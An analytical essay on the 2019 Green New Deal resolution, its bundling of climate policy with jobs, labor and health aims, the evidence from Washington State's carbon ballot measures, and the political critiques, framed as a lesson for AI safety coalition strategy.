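# The Green New Deal's joining of climate policy to progressive economics, and what it suggests for AI safety

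## What the 2019 Green New Deal resolution contained

The Green New Deal refers to proposals that combine action against climate change with economic and social reform. The best-known American version is House Resolution 109, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced on February 7, 2019. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a fellow Democrat, introduced a companion resolution in the Senate the same day. The resolutions tied cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a guaranteed job for everyone, stronger unions, health care, housing and protection from monopolies. Supporters expected this combination to build a majority for climate action, while critics expected it to make climate action a cause of only one party. Which side was right matters to advocates of AI safety (work and policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI), who must now decide whether to tie their own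 cause to labor, equity or antitrust campaigns.

### From slogan to resolution

The name recalls the New Deal, President Franklin D. Roosevelt's public works, job programs and economic laws in response to the Great Depression. Environmentalists were using the term "Green New Deal" by 2003, according to WNYC's *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Releases Green New Deal Outline* (2019), and it gained ground in 2007, when the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman used it to describe the scale of energy investment he thought necessary. Tienhaara and Robinson, in *Routledge Handbook on the Green New Deal*, trace the first substantive plan to a British group of economists, journalists and politicians in 2008. In 2009, the United Nations Environment Programme proposed a global version, and South Korea gave the name to its stimulus package. Tienhaara and Robinson regard the Korean package as arguably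 only a plan for "green growth", so the name did not always imply a social program.

In the United States, the phrase "Green New Deal" moved to the center of Democratic politics in November 2018. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist, had beaten Joe Crowley, a member of the party's House leadership, in a primary that June. On November 13, a week after Democrats won back the House and before she took her seat, she joined a protest at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's House leader. The Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, had organized it. The Intercept's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Joins Environmental Activists in Protest* (2018) put attendance at more than 150, while the Sunrise Movement's own *Sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's Office* put it at 250. Police arrested 51 protesters, according to Democracy Now!'s *Police Arrest 51 Activists Demanding Climate Action from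 Pelosi* (2018).

The protesters wanted a Select Committee for a Green New Deal that would draw up a ten-year plan for a carbon-neutral economy. Pelosi had created a climate committee in 2007, chaired by Markey, but the activists complained that it had too little money and no real power to write legislation. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but the bill had gone mostly through a different committee and never reached a vote on the Senate floor. Ocasio-Cortez told The Intercept that among progressive issues climate change "always gets to the bottom of the barrel," and that she wanted the leadership to make it a priority. More sit-ins followed in December, with 143 arrests, and Sunrise Movement (2018) then counted over 22 Democrats in Congress who supported the new committee. Pelosi did not create the kind of committee the protesters had asked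 for. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and Markey set out the program in a resolution.

### What a non-binding resolution can do

A "sense of the House" resolution is a formal statement of opinion that only one chamber votes on and the President never signs. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) explains that such statements have no force of law and no formal effect on public policy. H. Res. 109 would therefore not have created a program, spent money or bound an agency, even if the House had adopted it.

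It could still send a signal to federal agencies, which watch these statements because Congress may later write the same opinion into law. A resolution can also serve as a platform within a party. Charles Tiefer, a law professor and former deputy general counsel of the House, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Jacobson, 2019) that the only comparable document he could recall offhand was the Contract with America, the Republican program of 1994. But Republican leaders had campaigned on the Contract as their own agenda, which Democratic leaders did not do with the Green New Deal in 2019.

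Writing a resolution rather than a bill probably affected the contents. The drafters of a bill have to settle who pays, who administers and which goal takes priority when two conflict. Ocasio-Cortez and Markey did not have to settle any of this, so they could easily list aims side by side.

### The text, part by part

The preamble of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 109* (2019) begins with climate science. It states that keeping warming below 1.5 degrees Celsius requires cutting global emissions by 40 to 60 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero, where removals balance emissions, by 2050. It then lists "several related crises," including falling life expectancy, hourly wages that have stagnated since the 1970s despite rising productivity, "antilabor policies," and the greatest income inequality since the 1920s. It also states that the average white family has 20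 times the wealth of the average black family and that women at the median earn about 80 percent as much as men.

A single clause in the preamble joins the two halves. It says that climate change and pollution have worsened "systemic injustices" by falling hardest on "frontline and vulnerable communities," a term that covers indigenous peoples, communities of color, migrants, deindustrialized towns, depopulated rural areas, the poor, women, the elderly and several other groups. By this account, climate change deepens inequality, but the preamble does not claim that the country must reduce inequality before it can cut emissions. The preamble then describes a national mobilization as a "historic opportunity" to create well-paid jobs, bring prosperity and economic security to everyone, and counteract systemic injustices, but does not include cutting emissions in that list.

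Paragraph 1 sets five goals:

- (A) net-zero emissions "through a fair and just transition for all communities and workers"
- (B) millions of good jobs, and economic security for everyone
- (C) investment in infrastructure and industry
- (D) clean air and water, resilience, healthy food, access to nature and a sustainable environment
- (E) justice and equity, by ending and repairing the oppression of frontline and vulnerable communities

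Only goal (A) mentions emissions.

Paragraph 2, the part of the resolution most like a climate plan, sets out a ten-year mobilization with fourteen projects to meet these goals. The country would meet all its power demand from "clean, renewable, and zero-emission energy sources," build efficient grids, and upgrade every existing building. It would remove pollution and greenhouse gases from manufacturing, farming and transport as far as technology allows, with money for electric vehicles, public transit and high-speed rail. Other projects cover forests and soils that store carbon, defenses against extreme weather, damaged ecosystems, hazardous waste sites and help for other countries. The social aims in this paragraph are mostly attached to physical projects, such as affordable electricity to the new grids and support for family farms to cleaner agriculture.

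After a short paragraph 3, which requires consultation with vulnerable communities, unions, businesses and others, paragraph 4 adds fifteen requirements, and the balance tips the other way. A few concern the machinery of the transition: public financing in 4(A), a duty on the government to count the full environmental and social costs of emissions in 4(B), clean energy research in 4(D). Most concern work, welfare and rights. Five of them drew much of the later argument:

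- 4(G) requires the mobilization to create union jobs at prevailing wages, hire locally, and guarantee "wage and benefit parity for workers affected by the transition."
- 4(H) is the job guarantee, a government promise of a paid job to everyone who wants one. The job comes with a wage that can support a family, family and medical leave, paid vacations and retirement security.
- 4(I) strengthens the right of all workers to organize, unionize and bargain collectively.
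- 4(N) promises every businessperson freedom from unfair competition and from domination by monopolies.
- 4(O) promises everyone high-quality health care, adequate housing, economic security, and clean water, clean air and healthy food.

The resolution introduces these fifteen items as things a Green New Deal "will require" to achieve its goals. That is partly true by definition, because one of the five goals is economic security for all, and health care and housing are means to it. The text contains no argument about whether they are also means to net-zero emissions.

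### Direct, compensating and separate items

Sorting the items by their relation to decarbonization helps in judging the combination. Decarbonization means cutting greenhouse gas emissions from energy, industry, transport, buildings and farming. An item is *direct* if it cuts or removes emissions, or supplies the means to do so. It is *compensating* if it goes to people, such as coal miners whose mines close, because the transition would hurt them. It is *separate* if it would reach the same people in the same way even in a country that had already stopped emitting.

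| Relation to decarbonization | Main items |
|---|---|
| Direct | Clean power 2(C), grids 2(D), buildings 2(E), manufacturing 2(F), farming 2(G), transport 2(H), natural carbon storage 2(J), other emission sources 2(M), counting the costs of emissions 4(B), clean energy research 4(D) |
| Compensating | Investment in places that depend on carbon-heavy industry 4(E), pay and benefit parity for affected workers in 4(G), protection of vulnerable communities from harm in 4(B) |
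| Separate | Job guarantee 4(H), right to organize 4(I), labor standards at all employers 4(J), action on monopolies 4(N), health care and housing 4(O) |

Some items are hard to sort. Defenses against extreme weather and the cleanup of waste sites are ordinary environmental policy, but they don't cut emissions. The rest of 4(G), on union jobs and local hiring, sets labor terms for the work of decarbonization. The trade rules in 4(K) include border adjustments, which can keep both jobs and pollution from moving abroad.

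The job guarantee is the hardest item to classify, and it matters most because Tienhaara and Robinson call it the centerpiece of the whole proposal. A laid-off miner could claim a job under 4(H), but so could a laid-off cashier in a city that never had a mine or a refinery, so it counts here as separate. Its defenders see it as insurance for anyone the transition might harm. The text gives them some support, since the compensating group is small and includes no dedicated fund for miners or oil workers, and the universal promises would have to provide much of the compensation. Tienhaara and Robinson go further and reject the idea that any of these items is unrelated to climate, because they consider unequal power among the root causes of climate change. The classification does not refute their view, because it records whom a policy reaches and why, and leaves open whether the policy helps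 climate action indirectly, for instance by winning it votes.

### What the text left open

Ocasio-Cortez and Markey took no position on several questions that divide people who want climate action. "Zero-emission" sources could include nuclear power, and perhaps fossil fuel plants that capture their carbon. Markey called the resolution "silent on any individual technology" (Sobczyk, *5 things to know about the 'Green New Deal'*, 2019). A fact sheet from Ocasio-Cortez's office called for an end to nuclear power, but the office soon backed away from it. The magazine *Peace News* reprinted the text as Ocasio-Cortez and Markey's *The Green New Deal resolution* (2019), with an introduction that explained the resolution's looser wording as an attempt to build the biggest possible coalition.

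The resolution's loose wording drew criticism from the left. On the day of its release, environmental groups objected that nothing in the text would stop new drilling, fracking or pipelines, and that the words "oil" and "natural gas" do not appear in it. Common Dreams carried their statement in *Any Green New Deal Must Directly Address Fossil Fuels* (2019).

The resolution also omits carbon pricing, which makes emitters pay for each ton through a tax or tradable permits. The duty in 4(B) to account for the costs of emissions is compatible with a carbon tax but does not require one. According to WNYC, Ocasio-Cortez's office told reporters that a tax could be "a tiny part" of the package.

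The resolution's deadline for net-zero emissions is unclear. The preamble gives 2050 as the date for reaching net zero worldwide, but paragraph 2 assigns all five goals, including net zero, to a ten-year mobilization. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of going carbon-neutral in ten years. Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher then at Harvard, told NPR that the proper target was about 2050 and that even this would be an enormous challenge.

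The resolution also has no budget. Fortune (2019) expected the plan to cost trillions of dollars and reported that Ocasio-Cortez had in mind a mix of taxes and deficit spending, with economic growth justifying the spending. The resolution's social provisions vary in detail. They name no health insurance system, but they specify paid vacations for everyone with a guaranteed job, which is more detail than the resolution gives any energy technology.

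### The sponsors, and why they matter

Ocasio-Cortez introduced H. Res. 109 with 67 cosponsors, all Democrats. The total later rose to 102 sponsors, none of them Republican, according to LegiScan's *US HR109* (2019). The companion resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 59* (2019), had eleven original cosponsors besides Markey: ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them. Six of the eleven ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. The House sent its version to eleven committees because it covered so many subjects, and never voted on it. The Senate's one vote on a related measure, in March 2019, was procedural and failed.

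Lawmakers kept using the Green New Deal label after the 2019 resolution. Ocasio-Cortez and Markey reintroduced the resolution in 2021, and Ocasio-Cortez did so again in the 2023–2024 Congress. In August 2026, she, Sanders and Representative Delia Ramirez reintroduced the *Green New Deal for Public Housing Act* (2026).

The absence of Republicans does not show what they objected to. Francis Rooney of Florida, a Republican who co-chaired the bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus, had helped propose a carbon tax in November 2018. When asked about the Green New Deal shortly before the text came out, he doubted that the country could manage without a substantial amount of fossil fuel for the foreseeable future. This objection to the speed of decarbonization would also apply to a plan without a job guarantee.

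Three terms help distinguish the possible explanations. *Bundling* means combining policies on different subjects in one proposal, so people must support or oppose them together. The *partisan gap* is Democrats' support for a policy minus Republicans' support, in percentage points. A *party cue* is a sign of which party backs a policy, which people use as a shortcut in forming their own opinion.

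In an invented example, 90 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans favor a rule that all electricity must come from clean sources, so the partisan gap is 40 points. When the rule is bundled with a job guarantee, Republican support drops to 30 percent, Democratic support holds, and the gap grows to 60 points. Now suppose that the rule is not bundled with anything, but people are told that its 102 sponsors are all Democrats. If Republican support drops to 30 percent, the gap is again 60 points. In the first case, a sponsor could win Republicans back by dropping the job guarantee. In the second, the party label caused the drop, so the sponsor would need Republican cosponsors instead. The real resolution had both the bundle and the party label from the start, so an ordinary poll about it measures their combined effect.

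## The case for joining climate policy to economic reform

Organizers and academics have made four arguments, absent from the resolution, for joining social aims to climate aims. People often conflate them because they all support a Green New Deal, but they rest on different assumptions, and each would justify a different part of the resolution.

### Benefits that people notice soon

A carbon tax raises households' fuel costs immediately, while the climate benefit arrives over decades and is shared by the whole world. In their late 2019 essay *A plan for equitable climate policy in the United States*, Stokes and Mildenberger argue that carbon taxes make this mismatch worse by focusing debate on short-term costs. They note that one in three Americans already struggles to pay electricity bills, so fossil fuel companies can pose as defenders of the poor.

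The two political scientists want people to see the benefits of climate policy first. They propose a national clean electricity standard, along with public spending on transit, affordable housing and electric car rebates that buyers receive at the point of sale. They would fund this spending from the general budget. If Congress adopted a carbon price anyway, they would return the revenue in checks that people could recognize as coming from the climate law, rather than through the tax code.

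In July 2018, before the resolution existed, the Sunrise Movement tested the jobs version of this message in a survey it commissioned with the think tank Data for Progress and the climate group 350 Action. According to The Nation's *Why the Best New Deal Is a Green New Deal*, 55 percent of Americans supported community job creation whether or not the jobs were green, but opposition was 18 percent for green jobs and 23 percent for generic ones. This is evidence that a climate label does not reduce support for a jobs program. The case for joining the two depends on the reverse claim, that jobs make a climate program more popular. To support that claim, Stokes and Mildenberger cite their own survey experiment with Parrish Bergquist, in which adding economic and social policies raised support for climate policy.

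The argument assumes that people will notice the benefits and credit them to the climate law before the next election. It fits spending on visible local projects, such as building upgrades in 2(E) and public transit in 2(H), and the union jobs in 4(G). It fits health care less well, because voters would notice free health care, but a later Congress could keep it and repeal the emissions rules. By contrast, a dividend check funded by a carbon tax would end if Congress repealed the tax.

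### Compensation for workers and regions

Decarbonization closes particular mines and power plants, and workers there know well in advance that they will lose out. Stokes and Mildenberger warn that weak programs, which push these workers into early retirement or entry-level service jobs, undermine support for the transition. They want workers to get either a dignified retirement or training for well-paid work in the same community. They also point to a 2019 Colorado law that lets utilities refinance the debt on coal plants at lower cost if they close the plants early. Part of the money goes to a fund for nearby workers and towns. Rural electric cooperatives, which got 65 percent of their electricity from fossil fuels in 2017, might need similar debt relief.

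Fear of climate policy reaches well beyond coal towns. Fergus Green, a political theorist at University College London, describes a "trepidation" that extends to middle-class households worried about fuel and electricity prices. In an interview with Cunningham (2022), in *Q&A*, Green agreed that the Yellow Vest protests, which followed a 2018 rise in French fuel taxes, were an example. Green also conceded that opponents can stir up fear of higher costs even among people to whom a policy redistributes money. This is a problem for the case for joining climate policy to economic reform, because promising more compensation may not help if people do not believe they will get it.

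The argument works only if the people who would lose from a climate law can block it, and would trust an offer of compensation enough to stop. It supports the compensating items in the resolution, but does not by itself justify universal health care. A miner who loses health insurance along with a job needs coverage, but a fund for displaced workers could provide it without insuring the whole country. To justify a universal program, an advocate has to add that fear of economic loss is too widespread for any targeted fund to address. Green makes that argument and wants financial security for everyone, with the job guarantee as one way to provide it.

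### Inequality as a cause of emissions

Green and Noel Healy, a geographer at Salem State University, went further in a 2022 paper in *One Earth*, arguing that inequality drives emissions and that reducing it is therefore climate policy. They drew on research from economics, geography and sociology. Green gave Cunningham their five-part slogan for the argument: consumption, production, obstruction, trepidation and non-cooperation.

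Consumption is the simplest part, since richer people buy more things, which take energy to make and run. Production and obstruction are linked because companies and wealthy investors use their money to weaken climate rules and win subsidies for coal and gas. In *Inequality fuels the climate crisis*, an op-ed in The Hill, Green and Healy list the methods as lobbying, party finance, deceiving the public and repressing protest. Non-cooperation is about trust. Climate policy requires citizens to accept costs now for benefits later, but in very unequal countries many people think the government serves the rich and will not deliver those benefits. Inequality also divides social groups, which makes them less willing to sacrifice for a common purpose.

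Green and Healy were responding to people they call "carbon centrists", such as the climate scientist Michael Mann, who feared that a "laundry list" of social programs would drive away moderates. They reviewed 29 Green New Deal proposals, mostly American and European, and identified three kinds of policy that set them apart from ordinary climate plans. The first provides necessities in low-carbon form, such as efficient housing with no gas connection. The second provides financial security, for example through a job guarantee. The third shifts power, mainly through labor laws that favor unions. Healy told Salem State University (2022) that billionaire wealth taxes and union reforms were a "key plank of climate policy" and not a left-wing wish list.

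Only this argument makes the separate items, such as the right to organize in 4(I) and action on monopolies in 4(N), climate measures in their own right; in the others, they are a way to win votes. But parts of the evidence for it are weak. Green told Cunningham that the direct evidence on trust was the most complicated of the five, and that assigning all of a product's emissions to its final buyer is somewhat arbitrary.

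A further problem for the consumption link comes from two of the advocates, Stokes and Mildenberger, who object to carbon pricing because poorer households depend on cheap goods made with fossil fuels. The rich emit more in total because they spend more in total. But if poorer households spend more of each dollar on such goods, moving a thousand dollars from a rich family to a poor one could leave emissions unchanged or even raise them.

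Obstruction is the more convincing link, since oil companies spend heavily to oppose climate laws. Yet Norway, which has one of the world's more equal income distributions, is still a major exporter of oil and gas. New union and antitrust laws would also take years to shift political power, and Congress would first have to pass them despite opposition from many of those who now block climate bills.

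### A larger coalition

The last argument is that economic reforms can attract people who will work to pass a climate law. If climate change ranks last among progressive issues, as Ocasio-Cortez complained, one remedy is to attach it to issues that rank higher. In *Washington votes no on a carbon tax — again*, published in Vox, the journalist David Roberts (2018) wrote that unions and low-income communities have urgent problems of their own and will not organize for a policy unless it offers them something tangible.

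Green told Cunningham that there is not much of a political center left to cooperate with, so his aim is to mobilize enough voters on the left and center-left to win outright and then pass the program. He admitted that even this was very challenging. His best American example was Michelle Wu, who won Boston's mayoral election on a Green New Deal platform, but Boston votes heavily Democratic.

Polls suggest that equity provisions do little to reduce Democratic voters' support for climate policy. For *Democrats Support a Just Green New Deal*, NoiseCat, McElwee and Ray asked likely Democratic primary voters whether 40 percent of clean energy spending should go to low-income communities. The voters first read a case against the idea, including a warning that too broad a focus would make bipartisan climate laws harder to pass. They still favored it by 62 percent to 19 percent. Support was 74 percent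 among Black voters, 65 percent among Latinos and 58 percent among whites.

It is harder to show that joining climate policy to economic reform makes voters more enthusiastic. The Nation reported that among eligible voters who were excited about the 2018 elections, 55 percent said they were more likely to back a candidate who supported a green jobs guarantee, and 52 percent said the same of a candidate who simply supported 100 percent renewable energy. Among Democrats both figures were 81 percent, so the jobs guarantee seems to have added very little support.

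This argument holds only if a broad program attracts more support than it repels, and if the new supporters fight for the emissions cuts as well as for their own items. It can support any item in the resolution, whether or not the item relates to decarbonization, as long as a useful ally wants it. This makes it the most flexible of the four arguments and the hardest to limit, because it gives no reason to stop adding items.

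### Washington State's two ballot measures

Washington voters rejected a narrow carbon tax in 2016 and a broader carbon fee in 2018. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) describes the two designs as a choice for climate advocates between appealing to the middle and appealing more strongly to the left.

| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
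| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months, then up 3.5% a year plus inflation to a limit of $100 | $15 from 2020, then up $2 a year plus inflation until the state was on track for its climate goals |
| Use of the money | Sales tax cut from 6.5% to 5.5%, rebates for low-income workers, lower taxes on manufacturers | 70% to clean air and energy, 25% to water and forests, 5% to communities |
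| Lead group | Carbon Washington | Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy |
| Yes vote | 40.75% | 43.44% |
| Spending in favor | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

The economist Yoram Bauman led the campaign for I-732 through his group, Carbon Washington. To attract moderates and conservatives, the group made the tax revenue-neutral by using the proceeds to cut other taxes. The Alliance, a coalition of environmental, labor and social justice groups, tried and failed to negotiate a compromise. According to Anderson and colleagues, most of its members then opposed the measure or declined to support it. They feared a state budget shortfall and felt that Bauman had not consulted them. They also wanted to spend the money on green jobs and poor communities, which they thought polled better than tax cuts.

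A critic writing in Common Dreams (2016) called a just transition for workers and vulnerable communities a "tactical obligation" as well as a moral one. The Northwest Progressive Institute (2015) had predicted that conservatives would reject any new tax, whatever it paid for. The prediction was correct among politicians, since Roberts counted only three Republican officeholders who endorsed I-732.

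I-732, the measure that progressives rejected, may have been better for poor households than its successor. Roberts judged it strongly progressive in its effect on incomes, perhaps more so than the later measure. The Tax Policy Center pointed out that a state can spend carbon revenue on progressive causes and still collect it disproportionately from people with low incomes. But I-732 delivered its benefits through tax changes that few people would notice, and no group stood to gain enough to campaign for it.

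The Alliance built I-1631 in the opposite order, forming a coalition before writing the policy. The president of the state labor council sat on the Alliance's governing board. After more than a year of talks, the Alliance settled on a plan that reserved 35 percent of the revenue for projects benefiting communities with high pollution and poor health, and set aside money for low-income energy bills and for fossil fuel workers. Carbon Washington endorsed the plan. The oil industry fought it, and BP America alone contributed $13.15 million to the opposition, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)*.

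Anderson and colleagues compared results in 6,038 voting precincts, sorted by their 2016 presidential vote into ten groups of equal size. In the six more liberal groups, I-1631 outperformed I-732 by an average of about 5.6 points, which added 3.35 points to the statewide total. In the four more conservative groups, it did worse by an average of about 1.7 points, which subtracted 0.66 points. The net gain was far too small for the measure to pass. Support rose by 12.5 points in the most liberal group, but even if all six liberal groups had matched that increase, I-1631 would have reached only 47.6 percent statewide.

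Too much else changed between the two votes to attribute the 2.7-point improvement to bundling. The first vote took place in a presidential election and the second in a midterm with Donald Trump in office. Opponents spent about 22 times as much the second time. The price schedules also differed, and the ballot called one measure a tax and the other a fee.

The designs may have caused some of these differences. I-732 lost left-wing allies because of what it left out, and the oil companies may have spent more in 2018 because they thought a united left could win. Two elections are too few to separate the appeal of the contents from the effects of the campaigns they provoked.

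I-1631 was also much less broad than the resolution. Almost all of its spending was direct, compensating or at least environmental, and it included no job guarantee, health care or antitrust policy. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence about the separate items, but it does count partly against the first argument. The campaign promised visible local projects, yet opponents managed to portray the measure as a tax increase with no visible benefits, according to an analysis of the vote in The Hill. The coalition argument held up somewhat better. Seattle Transit Blog (2018) credited the campaign with bringing in organized labor and activists of color, whom environmental groups had struggled to work with before, but the measure still lost in a state that reliably votes Democratic.

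The gap between polls and votes matters for all four arguments. On the day of the 2018 election and the day before, Anderson and colleagues surveyed people across the country about a measure like I-1631. After the responses were weighted to match the electorate, 67 percent said they would vote for it. Support in Washington, where people had lived through two real campaigns, was about 20 points lower than among similar people elsewhere. In a later version of the study, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2022) forecast that no other state was liberal enough to pass either measure.

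Washington State's legislature eventually set a carbon price through a cap-and-trade law passed in 2021. In 2024, 62 percent of voters voted against repealing it. This is consistent with the visible-benefits argument, because the program was already running and had money to spend, but voters also tend to leave existing laws alone.

### The energy unions' objections

Advocates of the Green New Deal counted on unions to join them, but the unions whose members mine coal and run power plants objected about a month after the resolution came out. The energy committee of the AFL-CIO (2019), the country's largest union federation, wrote to Markey and Ocasio-Cortez on March 8. Cecil Roberts of the United Mine Workers and Lonnie Stephenson of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers signed for the committee, and ten national unions backed the letter, according to The Washington Times (2019).

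In its letter, the committee accepted that climate change needed a response and welcomed the resolution's call for labor rights. But it objected that the resolution had too few specific solutions for its members' jobs, lacked an engineering basis, and made promises that were "not achievable or realistic." It would not accept proposals that could cause "immediate harm" to millions of members and their families. Some headlines attributed these views to the whole AFL-CIO, although the letter came from the committee whose unions had the most to lose.

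Advocates answer the complaint about jobs first with the resolution's promise of wage and benefit parity. Stokes and Mildenberger, writing later that year, conceded that much clean energy work was nonunion and that many unions had strong ties to carbon-heavy industries. To keep labor's support, they proposed that government funding for clean energy favor unionized workers. This is a reasonable reply, but the resolution included no fund or figure for parity, so the committee had grounds to discount that promise.

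The complaint about realism is harder to answer because it concerns the direct items. The committee liked the labor rights in the package but still rejected the speed of the energy transition, and adding more labor rights would not have changed that. A slower timetable or a funded guarantee for particular workers might have, and neither requires a universal program.

### The advocates' position by 2026

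Ocasio-Cortez was still joining the two agendas in August 2026 with the reintroduced public housing bill, which would renovate public housing and cut its emissions in the same program. The bill joins them much more tightly than the resolution does, since each renovated building serves both aims. The academic case is older. Stokes and Mildenberger wrote their essay in 2019, and Green and Healy published their paper a few months before Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. Neither these works nor the polling that Sunrise commissioned in 2018 can show whether the writers or respondents still held the same views in 2025 or 2026.

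## The case for keeping them apart, and how Republicans used the Green New Deal

Many critics of the Green New Deal's breadth also wanted to cut emissions. They included economists who favored a carbon tax, centrist Democrats, and conservatives who accepted climate science. Republican leaders in Congress instead used the Green New Deal as a *foil*, a rival party's proposal that they kept attacking in order to define that party. The critics thought bundling climate policy with progressive economics made this easy, but the history of the Republican campaign only partly supports this view.

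### Critics who wanted climate action

The economists' alternative was a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return to households in equal payments, or dividends. In January 2019, about three weeks before Ocasio-Cortez introduced the resolution, the Climate Leadership Council published a statement supporting such a tax. More than 3,300 economists eventually signed it, including 27 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the Federal Reserve, according to The Week's *Why the Green New Deal is more realistic than a carbon tax*. The statement did not mention the Green New Deal, but Ted Halstead, who helped write it, contrasted the two proposals in the press. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, quoted him describing the Green New Deal as one of two routes open to the country.

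Others objected to the social aims directly. Slaughter and Rees, both at Dartmouth's business school, called the aims laudable in *The Green New Deal and AOC* and asked what they had to do with climate change. But they also guessed that economic anxiety would make many people willing to accept a plan that joined the two subjects, which the advocates were counting on.

Nisbet (2019), a communication scholar, described a "pragmatic-minded" group of centrist Democrats around Nancy Pelosi that was heeding the lessons of the failed 2009 cap-and-trade bill. The left of the party drew a different lesson. Stephen Stromberg, an editorial writer at The Washington Post, said in Living on Earth's *Carbon Pricing and the Green New Deal* that the bill's defeat had made environmentalists doubt the political appeal of carbon pricing. That doubt helped explain why Markey, who had worked on the bill, left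 carbon pricing out of the resolution.

An essay in Democracy Journal took a middle position. It supported more attention to environmental justice and to workers in the transition, but argued that health care, housing and jobs needed their own policies because even the best climate policies would not fix them. Its approach would, in effect, keep the compensating items in the resolution and drop the separate ones.

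The best-known conservative critic was Jerry Taylor, then president of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, who had argued against climate policy for years before changing his mind. In *An Open Letter to Green New Dealers* (2019), Taylor wrote as "a friend who wants your movement to succeed." He argued that serious climate action would have to come from the country's existing institutions, so the movement's strategy amounted to "political malpractice." Emptywheel's blog post *The Politics Of The Green New Deal* (2019) quoted this passage and dismissed it as conventional wisdom.

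Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, accepted that people were causing climate change and proposed a "New Manhattan Project" of clean energy research, a narrow plan with no social policies.

### Three ways an added item can lose support

The simplest argument for keeping the policies apart is that each one brings its own opponents. Suppose 60 of 100 senators favor a clean electricity standard and 55 favor universal health care, but only 45 favor both. If no senator will accept one to get the other, a bill that joins them gets 45 votes, although each part had a majority. The advocates' coalition argument relies on the opposite effect, in which a senator who cares a great deal about health care accepts an electricity standard that he or she would otherwise have opposed. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly people feel about the part they dislike, so good polling for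 each item isn't enough to show that the combination has support.

Bundling also gives people who don't object to wind farms, such as private health insurers, a reason to fight a climate bill. Republicans used this to attack the plan. *Democrats Refuse to Vote for Green New Deal They Endorsed* (del Guidice, 2019) reported that before the Senate vote in March 2019, John Thune of South Dakota called it a "socialist fantasy" that would put the government in charge of people's health care as well as their heating.

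A second way is through what an item signals. Someone with no firm opinion about power grids may notice that the grid plan comes with a job guarantee and stronger unions, and conclude that it belongs to the left. Even someone who would gain from the job guarantee may conclude this. Taylor made this point when he wrote that progressives' documents had given everyone to their right "plenty of ammunition to define you as radicals." The effect resembles a party cue, except that people infer the party from the plan's contents without anyone naming it. It may also last longer than the first effect. A sponsor who drops the job guarantee no longer has to face its opponents, but people may still see the rest of the plan as left-wing.

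The third way is suspicion. If a plan to stop global warming also promises paid vacations, a doubtful voter may decide that warming is a pretext for the rest. This could do more harm than the other two because it can reduce belief in the problem as well as support for the plan. Psychologists use the term "solution aversion" for a related habit, in which people who dislike a remedy play down the problem itself. Some progressives had given grounds for the suspicion. Nisbet pointed to Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which described climate change as the best chance to right the "festering wrongs" of colonialism and slavery.

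### What Saikat Chakrabarti said

People who think climate was a pretext usually cite Saikat Chakrabarti, who was Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff and helped write the Green New Deal. In May 2019 he said that it "wasn't originally a climate thing at all" and that the team saw it as a "how-do-you-change-the-entire-economy thing." The Washington Post reported the remark that July, and *AOC's top aide admits Green New Deal about the economy, not climate* (Shaw, 2019) repeated it for Fox News.

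Chakrabarti made the remark to Sam Ricketts, climate director for Washington State governor Jay Inslee, who was running for president mainly on climate policy. Chakrabarti also asked whether Inslee's team saw the Green New Deal as a climate plan, so this was a conversation between allies about how to think of the program. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site, described the remark as a statement about "tearing down the economy," a phrase Chakrabarti had not used. The conservative group FreedomWorks announced that the truth had finally come out about a plan "to deceive America," according to PJ Media (2019).

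Chakrabarti gave a fuller account to the economist Noah Smith in early 2021, in Noahpinion's *Saikat Chakrabarti, creator of the Green New Deal*. He said the team had wanted to push Democratic presidential candidates to compete over the size of their climate plans. It had also wanted to end the choice between jobs and climate by rebuilding the middle class through the work of cutting emissions. The model was the mobilization for the Second World War, which had helped defeat fascism and end the Depression. Chakrabarti did not oppose carbon taxes, but he thought they were far too small on their own and suspected that people in Washington liked them because they suited bipartisanship.

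This account came after two years of attacks, and Chakrabarti had good reason to put climate first in it. But the resolution had listed high-wage jobs and economic security among its five goals from the day it came out, so the remark didn't reveal a hidden aim. It is good evidence that the drafters wanted economic reform for its own sake, but weak evidence that they cared little about climate change. It was still effective in attacks on the plan because it was short and came from one of the plan's own writers.

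### The fact sheet and the resolution

Much of the early ridicule came from a list of frequently asked questions that Ocasio-Cortez's office released with the resolution. One version went to NPR and another appeared on her website. FactCheck.org's *The Facts on the 'Green New Deal'* compared both versions with the resolution and with what Republicans said about it.

| Subject | Fact sheet | Resolution | Republican claim |
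|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | The goal is net zero because the country may not "fully get rid of farting cows and airplanes" in ten years | Cut farm emissions as far as technology allows, working with farmers and ranchers | Trump: people could no longer own cows |
| Air travel | Build enough high-speed rail that flying is no longer necessary | Invest in high-speed rail; no mention of air travel | Representative Liz Cheney: the plan would outlaw plane travel |
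| Work | Economic security for those "unable or unwilling to work" | Economic security for everyone, and a guaranteed job | Democrats would pay people who refuse to work |
| Nuclear power | No new plants, and a move away from existing ones | No mention | The plan rejects a proven source of clean power |
| Armed forces | No mention | No mention | Trump: the plan would eliminate the military |

The claim about the military may have come from the Green Party's separate Green New Deal, which would halve military spending. The other claims exaggerated things that Ocasio-Cortez's staff had written. The sentence about cows explained why the plan would not try to remove them within ten years, but suggested that the writers would have liked to. The resolution's wording, "all people of the United States," includes people who do not want to work, so the fact sheet spelled out a reading that the resolution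 allowed.

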